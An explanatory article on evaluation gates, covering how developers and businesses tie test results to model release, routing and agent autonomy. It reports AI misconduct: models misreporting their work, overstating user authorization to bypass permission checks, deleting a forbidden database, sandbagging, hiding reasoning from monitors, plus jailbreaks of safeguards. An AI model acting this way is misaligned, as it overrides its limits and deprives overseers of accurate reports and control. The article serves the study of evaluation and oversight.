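# Using evaluation results to decide model release, routing and agent autonomy

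## What is an evaluation gate?

An evaluation gate is a rule that allows a decision about an AI model to go ahead only if test results meet a stated condition. Companies that build large models apply gates before their staff start relying on a new model and before they sell access to it. Companies that buy access apply them when choosing a model for a task or deciding how much an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools as well as answering questions) may do without a person's approval. Some gates are part of published company policies, while others are just a number that an engineering team has agreed on.

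### One model, four decisions

In June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with extra safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves) but fewer safeguards, and it went to a small group of vetted partners who defend critical software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report published with the model, covers both.

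Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 before its release. The card, dated the day of the release, already reports on jobs they had given the model, such as translating the prompts of a safety test. The developer itself decides whether to allow internal use, and a mistake would first affect its own systems. Mythos 5 once reported a production release as healthy without checking it sufficiently. In another case it tried to claim that a human had written its code, which would have let the code skip a second review. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) had suggested testing models before internal use, particularly coding assistants, because a model that writes code for AI researchers could also insert subtle vulnerabilities into it.

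Anthropic also decided whether to release the model publicly, a decision in which a mistake can affect people outside the company. It treated the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, a level it calls CB-1. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Wrongly placing the model below CB-2 could help someone make a weapon, while being overcautious would keep a useful model from everyone else.

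Once Fable 5 was on sale, software took over the third decision, which model answers a given request. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor the conversation, check for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. When one flags a cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. People at Anthropic choose how easily the classifiers trigger, and according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they deliberately chose a setting that catches many requests that are probably harmless. With this setting, a programmer unnecessarily gets a weaker answer more often than an attacker gets a stronger one. A business that pays for several models makes a similar choice with lower stakes, between a cheap model that may get the task wrong and an expensive one that the task may not need.

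The fourth decision is what a model may do as an agent without asking, and the customer who connects the model to files and accounts makes much of it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that show what can go wrong. An AI assistant from Replit, a software company, deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user confirmation it was supposed to get. Developers also make this decision for their own agents. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its monitoring had caught Mythos 5.1, the successor model, working around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. This and similar behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs of the model), or fewer than 100 per million.

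### A small test and its parts

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refund requests. Its staff write twenty customer messages, match each one to an order in a copy of the shop's database, and decide in advance what the returns policy requires in each case. The agent reads each message and either issues a refund or declines. A short program then checks the database to see whether the agent issued refunds only in the cases that called for them, and in all of those cases. The tasks, the fixed conditions and the scoring rule together make up an *evaluation*.

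The model handles 18 of the 20 messages correctly, so its *score* is 90%. The shop wants 95%, which is the *threshold*, the level at which the decision changes. The *gate* is the whole rule: the agent may issue refunds of up to $50 without approval only if it scores at least 95%. Since it scored 90%, it still needs approval. The shop based the threshold on its view of what a wrong refund costs, rather than on the test. A shop where a clerk checks every refund might reasonably settle for 80%.

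A language model by itself only produces text. The *harness* is the software that gives it instructions, supplies the tools for looking up orders and issuing refunds, and runs it through the twenty messages. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, divides this software into the agent harness, which enables the model to act, and the evaluation harness, which runs the tasks, records the steps and grades the results. The guide notes that a test of "an agent" is always a test of the model and its harness together. If the shop later gives the agent different tools, the 90% will have been measured on a different combination from the one in use.

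Now suppose the instructions in the first round left out the returns policy. Someone adds it, and the score rises to 19 out of 20. The model hasn't changed, but the testers have drawn out more of what it can do, which specialists call *elicitation*. The same thing happened with OpenAI's GPT-3. Shevlane and colleagues recount that the model had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps significantly improved its performance.

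The agent passes with 19 out of 20, but the scoring program checked only the database. The *transcript*, the full record of a run with its instructions, outputs, visible reasoning and tool calls, may show problems that the database doesn't. For example, the transcripts might show that in two of the nineteen successes the model declined the refund without opening the order. Both decisions would be correct, but they would be guesses. The opposite mismatch also occurs. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent that ends its transcript by saying it has booked a flight, when the database may hold no reservation.

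### Three kinds of evaluation

The refund test is a *reliability evaluation*. It measures whether a model does a job correctly and consistently, and a high score lets the model through the gate. The main risk for the shop is therefore an inflated score. The test messages may be easier than real customers' messages, they may have appeared in the model's training data, or the grader may give credit for guesses. A test can also score a model too low. Anthropic's guide describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 used a loophole in the airline's policy to get the customer a better result, but the test as written counted this as a failure. An error like that delays a good agent, which usually does less damage than letting a bad one through.

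An accurate average can also mislead, because it doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. Rabanser and colleagues propose measuring this consistency separately. They run each task many times, compute (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and average the result over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. For example, two refund agents could both average 90%. One might fail the same two messages every time, for a consistency of 1, while the other fails every message one time in ten, for a consistency of 0.64. The shop can send the two types of request that the first agent fails to a clerk, but it can't predict which requests the second will fail. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in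 reliability.

They also leave harm out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1% would still have an excellent average. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory. These mean, roughly, that people can undo an agent's errors and keep it under control.

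A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. In the shop, the testers might ask the model to obtain refunds for orders that never existed, hoping for a score of zero. Real tests of this kind cover weapons and cyberattacks, and Shevlane and colleagues are concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. A model passes by scoring low, so one that performs below its real ability can pass when it shouldn't. The cause may be a poor prompt, a broken tool or a refusal that a determined user could get around. The model may also be underperforming on purpose, which Anthropic examined for Mythos 5. Careless elicitation in a reliability test can lead the shop to reject a good agent, but in a dangerous-capability test it can lead to the release of a hazardous model.

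According to Anthropic's guide for engineers, when a frontier model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task is most likely broken. But the same result lets a model through a dangerous-capability gate. Because the developer has an incentive to accept that result, someone has to show that the test could have produced a high score if the model had the ability.

An *alignment evaluation* tests what a model chooses to do, rather than what it can do. Suppose the shop's instructions require a manager's approval for refunds above $50, but the refund tool in the test does not enforce the limit. Any model that can refund $40 can refund $80, so the testers want to know whether it will. A perfect score is meaningful only if the model would behave the same way with real money and no one testing it. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of an agent that says it does not object to being shut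 down, which is poor evidence of what it would do if it could prevent the shutdown. They also warn that a model that can tell it is being tested could deliberately behave as desired until the test ends. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5 showed significant rates of such awareness and did not always say so. Adding more messages to the test makes the score depend less on luck, but it does not solve this problem if the model recognises the new messages as a test too.

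Shevlane and colleagues distinguished dangerous-capability evaluations from alignment evaluations, and left incompetent work to existing accuracy tests. As a rule of thumb, they proposed that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its aims go wrong. To deploy such a model, the developer needs very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence of alignment. Alignment evaluations therefore matter more as models become more capable, and Shevlane and colleagues expect them to be the hardest to build.

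### Outcomes other than pass and fail

Fable 5 is an example of release with restrictions. Its evaluation results were too worrying for Anthropic to release it publicly without safeguards but, in Anthropic's judgement, good enough to release it with them. Results can also lead to more testing. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes a common sequence. The developer first compares the new model with an older one already judged safe. If the comparison is inconclusive, the developer tests for a particular skill that experts consider a bottleneck, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. If no bottleneck remains, it simulates a substantial part of an attack with and without the model to measure how much the model helps.

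An evaluation can also lead to a delay. Shevlane and colleagues say a developer should postpone a training run, or pause one in progress, if the results are concerning enough. They advise against firm promises of a release date because these make delaying harder.

Permission can also end after release, as it did for Fable 5 within three days. Amazon researchers had found prompts that bypassed its safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone. Its later tests found that every other model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the bypass gave an attacker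 nothing new, but Anthropic had an interest in that finding. It still trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Access to Fable 5 returned on July 1, under an arrangement that *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called a fragile truce.

### The origin of capability thresholds

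The idea of tying safeguards to tested capabilities entered company policy in September 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published when the organisation was called ARC Evals, proposed that developers "gate scaling on concrete evaluations". Each developer would state in advance which capabilities its current protections could not handle, how it would detect them early, and whether it would pause if its protections fell behind. If a model could help build biological weapons, for example, the developer would have to block that use before deploying the model, even internally, and secure the weights against theft. That same month, Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which describes itself as a first-of-its-kind commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. METR expected the approach to appeal both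 to people who fear AI and to people who think it is too early to worry, since development would stop only where tests found danger. That argument depends on accurate tests, and METR conceded that nobody could yet be sure of building tests that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms.

Sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR had three policies to compare that August and twelve by the following March (METR, 2025). According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), all twelve describe safeguards for deployment, nine set capability thresholds, eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities in tests. Since January 2026, a California law has required large frontier developers to publish a framework of this kind, as Anthropic's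 *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains. The companies still write the terms and can change them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, grades AI companies, found that the updated frameworks of five leading developers sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

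## How do developers decide from test results whether to release a model?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy that connects test results to release decisions. Each policy starts by describing how a model could help cause severe harm, and the company derives a capability threshold from that description. Its staff test the model against the threshold, experts interpret the results, and senior people make the decision, which never depends on a score alone.

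### From a threat to a decision

The sequence is easiest to follow in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026). Google identifies the main routes by which a model could lead to severe harm in four areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions). For each route, it defines a *critical capability level*, the minimum a model would need to be able to do for the route to work. Version 3.1 added lower *tracked capability levels* in some areas, for significant but less than severe harm.

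Models improve between assessments, so Google also sets *alert thresholds*. An alert should go off early enough that no model reaches the critical level unnoticed before the next full assessment. For instance, if the critical level were completing a ten-step attack unaided, Google might set the alert at six steps. Its testers try to give the model the tools and computing budget that a real attacker might use. The alert can depend on expert opinion as well as scores.

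When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and plans a response, usually extra safeguards. If the model still seems far from the critical level and the risk acceptable, the response may include resetting the alert. This is useful because the next model can then trigger it again. But the same rule would let a company reset an alert simply because it was inconvenient, and only the company's own estimate of how far the model is from the critical level distinguishes a justified reset from an unjustified one.

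Google can still release a model that reaches a critical level. To decide, it prepares a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that the release is acceptably safe, and judges whether safeguards have reduced the remaining risk enough. It considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will offer the model and how often similar harm has occurred. If other public models can do the same things with few safeguards, Google may conclude that its own model adds little risk. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". If its internal governance bodies judge the remaining risk acceptable, they can also let a small group of trusted testers use a model without a full assessment.

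OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, while one at the Critical level could open up new routes. Before release, a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may reject the advice, with oversight from a board committee.

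Since version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its public models and some internal ones. If it then releases a significantly more capable model, it must explain how that model changes the report's analysis. Anthropic first did this in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5. It assessed the model under four headings: known chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models, and automated research. Earlier versions of the policy left the final decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer.

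### When models outgrow the tests

Before version 3, Anthropic relied more on tests that could rule a danger in or out. A *rule-out* test is a task that any dangerous model could do, so a model that fails it is not dangerous in that respect. Suppose any model that could help hackers much with a serious attack could also find a well-known flaw in a short program. A model that can't find the flaw is then ruled out, but one that finds it might be dangerous or might just be good at short programs. A *rule-in* test is so demanding that only a dangerous model could pass.

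A test has *saturated* when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is more capable. A developer deciding whether to release a model then loses its simplest evidence that the model is safe, and may have no proof that it is dangerous either. A harder test can help for a while, but some thresholds concern effects too large to reproduce in a test. For example, Anthropic's threshold for automated research is AI that compresses two years of progress into one, which no task lasting an afternoon can replicate.

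For Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined several kinds of evidence about automated research. It gave the model tasks, surveyed its own staff, collected examples of the model performing worse than Anthropic's researchers and engineers, and compared the model's general capability with the trend of earlier models. Mythos Preview had improved more than the trend predicted, which is what one would expect if AI were already speeding up AI research. Anthropic attributed the jump to other causes and concluded that the model was below the threshold, but it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

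Trends have an advantage over tests here because the threshold concerns the speed of progress. But they show an acceleration only after it has begun, and someone then has to work out the cause. Outsiders can't easily check that explanation, since it depends on how the company's researchers did their work.

Google's framework also allows evidence from what the company's own researchers achieve with a model. This is a reasonable guide to what the model can do in AI research, because Google does not expect anyone to try much harder than its researchers already do. Tests for weapons or cyberattacks have to be conservative, because other people may try much harder than Google's testers to get the most out of a model.

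A developer can also treat the result of a saturated test as inconclusive, as Anthropic did for a manipulation test in its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. This is more accurate than calling the result a pass or a fail, but the decision then depends on whatever other evidence the company has.

The alignment results for Mythos Preview show another reason to assess risk as a whole. Anthropic rated the model's misalignment risk as very low but higher than that of previous models, even though it was the best-aligned model Anthropic had trained by nearly every measure it had. A more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves, so risk can rise while alignment scores improve. Developers who looked only at those scores would miss the increase.

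Anthropic judged Mythos Preview's catastrophic risk to be low overall, but decided against general release because of a danger outside the four headings. Without human help, the model could find and exploit *zero-day* vulnerabilities (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic had already put the model through a 24-hour review before wide internal use. Outside the company, it offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work, hoping that defenders would find the flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

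Anthropic adds in a footnote that its scaling policy did not require this decision. A policy can restrict release only for the threats its writers thought to include, and here the company used its own judgement to fill a gap in the policy. But on Anthropic's own reading, the policy would not have prevented its leaders from selling the model to everyone.

### OpenAI's cyber decisions

OpenAI's framework covers cyberattacks. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but applied the safeguards as a precaution. Under a rule like this, uncertainty leads to more protection. Wrongly treating a model as High does fairly little harm, because the model can still be sold and the main burden falls on legitimate users whose requests the safeguards block.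 OpenAI later treated its GPT-5.6 models as High too, but judged that they fell short of the higher level, Critical.

In August, OpenAI thought that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical, and on September 1 it concluded that the model was. Under the definition in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if, without human intervention, it can find zero-day flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

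OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but the result was hard to interpret because its training data might have included information about those vulnerabilities. OpenAI then built a new version from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Astra ran its own code on the target much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used far less output. It also found and exploited two zero-day flaws that were not part of the test.

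Both versions start from known flaws, but the definition of Critical concerns unknown ones. Experts therefore tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the sandbox, the barrier meant to contain web code. If someone opened a file in the browser, the attack could run commands on their computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine. OpenAI concluded from the combined evidence that Astra met the threshold.

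A strict reader could object that the definition refers to "many" systems, while OpenAI describes expert results for only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to judge whether two systems were enough, and it did so cautiously. Waiting until Astra had broken into dozens of critical systems would have meant building a stock of dangerous exploits to settle a classification.

At the Critical level, OpenAI had to protect the model during development. It had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a cyber test. It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the main one on August 28 under new security requirements. It also delayed parts of Astra's own development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

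Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had to be satisfied that attackers could not misuse it and that it would not attack anything on its own initiative. To test for misuse, OpenAI tried prompts designed to get round the model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Since about one in twelve still got past the model, OpenAI relied on further protections, including classifiers and stricter treatment of accounts it considered risky. It initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Everyone else got a version that OpenAI expected would also obstruct some legitimate work. The Next Web (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations received Astra first, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days.

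To test for the second danger, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the cyber test behind the Hugging Face incident and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach them in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say more about the limits of this evidence, including that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings.

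OpenAI's monitoring of the reasoning that its models write down as they work had also become a weaker safeguard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, reports that Astra controls this reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI pointed out that these conditions were mostly artificial and that Astra violated restrictions less often overall. Both points favour release, but the second depends on alignment tests whose limits OpenAI later described.

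OpenAI's announcement gives no pass mark for any of these figures. The framework requires safeguards that reduce the risk sufficiently, and the company's leaders decide how much is sufficient. A fixed pass mark for any single safeguard would be hard to defend, because a refusal rate of 91.5% might be enough with good classifiers behind it but far too low without them. Without pass marks, however, outsiders can't tell how close Astra came to failing.

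### Models held back

In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model wasn't as good as OpenAI wanted at staying within its scope and authorization, or at telling users about the work it had done. These are alignment problems. OpenAI's framework sets its levels by capability, but alignment is still relevant to it because OpenAI counts a very high standard of alignment among the protections that a model with Astra's cyber abilities needs. The explanation Bloomberg quotes doesn't include any score that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to reach.

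The decision did not cover every GPT-6.1 model. On October 26, OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra and includes tests of whether it respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. OpenAI released the flagship's replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, together with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared the same day. The blogger thezvi quotes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. The model that OpenAI released was therefore worse than the one already on sale at reporting honestly to users, which was one of the two qualities that GPT-6.1 Astra had lacked. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra can't show whether the released model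 did better than GPT-6.1 Astra in this respect. thezvi takes even the similar scores as a bad sign, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and the challenges harder as models improve.

OpenAI corrected one problem before release. Both models had become easier to trick into giving harmful answers, so it changed the point at which they refuse high-risk requests. It also restricted the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals to a smaller group of approved users.

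GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released at the High level for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach that level. OpenAI tests for this ability in two stages. In the first, the model has to work out from code and logs why a research experiment failed, and write faster programs for an OpenAI chip. In the second, which is closer to a research job, it must shorten the training of a small language model, improve an already trained one on a fixed budget, and compete on machine-learning problems. thezvi considers these tests good enough only when OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the models internally.

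The evidence on biology was less consistent. OpenAI's own tests for the High level showed a slight decline from GPT-6 Astra, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Another, SecureBio, found some gains and some losses. OpenAI classed both models as High and began preparing for a Critical model by developing four scenarios for closer study. When evaluators disagree this much, someone has to decide which tests to believe. Relying on a threshold for any one test would have hidden the disagreement.

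OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems. Bloomberg reports that the company resumed only recently, after cutting off the models' internet access. An outside inspector could check whether a model in training has internet access. It would be much harder to check whether a model has become good enough at staying within its authorization, unless OpenAI says what standard it must meet.

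On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a broader pause. The company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed early training of its next model from November to January, and is using the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect model weights from theft. In future it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors.

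Amodei described the training delay as proactive and said that no safety or security risk had caused it. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, followed from what the company had found out about that model. Anthropic's training has a planned restart date, but the reported condition for resuming releases is that safeguards keep pace with development, which Anthropic will presumably judge for itself.

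The timing of the pause raises questions about Anthropic's motives. The company had gone public on November 19, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that its shares rose on news of the pause. She also noted growing criticism from the AI safety community, which Anthropic had once counted as its closest ally. Amodei called the delays costly, but a pause can cost sales and still reassure investors and critics. The rise in the share price suggests that commercial pressure won't always push a company towards release.

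### Can a developer fail its own gate?

If a developer sets its own thresholds, judges its own results and can revise both, it can always find a way to pass. OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework gives this objection some support. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk, but would now consider releasing a high-risk model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, so this change was smaller than it sounds. It is harder to excuse the other change, which lets OpenAI consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival has already released a similar one.

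Google considers what other public models can do, which has a similar effect. This reasoning is sound for any single release, because withholding a model does little good if attackers can use an equivalent. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

Developers can also satisfy their own rules by interpreting them generously. Critics suggested that Anthropic may have done this with Mythos Preview. Anthropic began using the model internally on February 24, 2026, and published its discussion of the risks six weeks later, on April 7. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that Anthropic's policy probably required the discussion sooner.

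The critic's stronger argument concerns outside access. Under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic had to publish a discussion when it *publicly* deployed a significantly more capable model. It published one on the day it announced the model and said that more than 40 organisations besides its launch partners had access. But the launch partners, which included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, had received access earlier, and Anthropic said that many partners had been using the model for several weeks. The policy did not define a public deployment, and the critic could see no principled reason why access for 40 extra organisations should count as one when access for some of the world's largest software companies did not.

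The other part concerns internal use. Anthropic had 30 days to publish a discussion after determining that an internal model posed "significant risks" beyond those of its public models. The critic found this case unclear because Anthropic had rated one of the risks as very low but higher than before, and a small increase need not be significant. The critic also asked Claude Opus 4.6, which called the case against Anthropic stronger. A larger gap was that the policy set no deadline for making the determination, so a company could use a model internally for months before the 30 days began.

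The critic thought the late publication mattered mainly because a company unable to follow its own checklist might also fail to follow one that required it to stop. The post does not include a reply from Anthropic, and the critic guessed at the company's arguments.

Developers can answer the general objection by pointing to the problems with fixed thresholds. Suppose OpenAI had promised in 2025 to treat any model that scored 90% on ExploitBench as Critical. Astra would have met that threshold, but possibly because it had seen the answers, and every later model would probably meet it too. The company would then have to keep a threshold that no longer measured anything or change it, and critics distrust such changes. A fixed threshold for biological weapons would not have helped with Mythos Preview either, because the danger lay in cybersecurity. Even a threshold that is still meaningful can't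 distinguish between models that exceed it. thezvi points out that OpenAI has no level above Critical, so its framework can't show how much more dangerous the next model is in cybersecurity.

Developers do not always approve their own models for release. In 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview even though its policy would have allowed a release, and OpenAI scrapped an update to its flagship product. These decisions show that the companies' leaders were willing to hold models back, but they are weaker evidence that the policies would restrain leaders who wanted to go ahead. The best evidence of such restraint is Astra, because the Critical level required protection during development and OpenAI delayed work while it put the protection in place. Even then, OpenAI itself decided that Astra had reached that level and that the safeguards were good enough.

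Developers can define "public deployment" and set a deadline for assessing internal models without specifying test scores. Benchmark saturation is therefore no reason to omit these rules, though it is a good reason to leave judgements about capability to experts. The critic of Anthropic's timing proposed counting any use outside the company as public, or at least defining the term clearly enough for several disinterested observers to agree on any given case. The critic also wanted Anthropic to finish its assessment before internal use begins.

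Developers could also make numerical thresholds last longer by building a test the same way each time but replacing its contents. OpenAI did something close to this when it rebuilt ExploitBench from recent vulnerabilities. A company could promise to rebuild the test for each new model and publish in advance the result that would count as a warning. Experts would still need to decide whether the new vulnerabilities were as hard as the old ones, but that is a narrower question than whether the model is safe to release.

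## How much testing shows that a threshold has been met?

A test score estimates how often a model would succeed on all tasks of the same kind, including those not in the test. The refund agent's score of 19 out of 20 met its shop's 95% threshold, but the test messages may have happened to be easy. A *95% confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of tests. For 19 out of 20, the interval is about 76% to 99%.

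Suppose another shop, where mistakes matter less, sets its threshold at 80%. Its staff write 50 messages, and the agent handles 42 correctly, or 84%. The *Wilson interval*, a standard method for success rates, contains every true rate *p* that lies within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of the score, where *n* is the number of tasks. For a true rate of 80%, that distance is about 11 percentage points. The score is only 4 points away, so 80% is inside the interval, which runs from about 71.5% to 91.7%. The agent may well be good enough, but the test hasn't shown it, since an agent with a true rate of 75% would get 42 or more right about one time in eleven.

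If the agent kept scoring 84%, the shop would need about 385 tasks before the whole interval was above 80%. (A simpler textbook formula, which uses the observed 84% in place of *p*, gives about 320.) But with 385 tasks, an agent whose true rate is exactly 84% would fail about half the time, because it would score below 84%. The chance that such an agent passes is the test's *statistical power*, and raising it to 80% would take about 750 tasks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for company policies, includes a commitment to measure power and disclose sample sizes.

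Tests of the most capable models can be far smaller. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. If those tasks had been pass-or-fail and the model had passed all five, its true success rate could still have been as low as 55%. METR called the evaluation preliminary and did not set out to verify any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Experts can learn something about what a model can do from a few hard tasks, but not how often it does it.

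### Failures too rare to see

Many gates depend on a failure that should almost never happen, and the test often finds none. The true rate is then still uncertain. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, it gets through *n* runs without failing with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that a clean record doesn't rule out at the 95% level:

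*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

An agent with no failures in 100 runs could therefore still have a failure rate near 3%, and one with no failures in 300 runs could have a rate near 1%. Whether such a rate is acceptable depends on how many actions the agent takes. The table assumes that each run tested one action, such as issuing a refund, and that the agent takes 2,000 such actions a day.

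| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 278 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 59 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.2 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. But a shop that could tolerate two wrong refunds a day would need 3,000 clean runs to be confident of staying within that limit. Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.1, which worked around its permissions in fewer than 0.01% of outputs, came from monitoring the model in use. A test would have needed about 30,000 clean runs to support a limit that low. The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra never went after the targets planted in its cyber test. The true rate could still be almost 6% if the test had 50 runs, or 0.3% if it had 1,000.

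### One success or every success

Suppose runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*. The chance of at least one success in *k* runs, which engineers call pass@*k*, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. This measure suits the case of an attacker who can retry after failing and needs to succeed only once. The chance that all *k* runs succeed, called pass^*k*, is *p*^*k*. It is the relevant measure for a business that leaves an agent working overnight and needs every job to go right.

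An attack that works 10% of the time has a 57% chance of working at least once in eight attempts. An agent that does each job correctly 90% of the time has a 43% chance of getting eight in a row right. It would need a success rate of almost 99% on each job to have a 90% chance of getting all eight right.

An average success rate can mislead both someone assessing danger, to whom it may look low, and someone planning unattended work, to whom it may look high. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported Claude Mythos Preview's results on hacking challenges as average success rates over five runs. A model that averaged 20% on a challenge would have an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. To interpret such an average, testers have to decide how many attempts a real attacker could make.

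Real runs are often not independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives figures for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had independently had a 50% chance of success, the model would have succeeded eight times in a row on only 0.4% of tasks and at least once in eight runs on 99.6%. With the pattern METR found, it would succeed eight times in a row on at least a third of tasks and at least once on at most about two thirds. An attacker who keeps retrying therefore gains less than independent runs would imply, and a business that gives the agent only the tasks it reliably completes gains more. Running each task several times and counting the results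 is safer than assuming independence, but METR's usual six runs per task still leave some doubt, because six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%.

### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure turns success rates into a length of time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks that take people anything from one second to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of these tasks and estimated the rest. Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its results:

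probability of success = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

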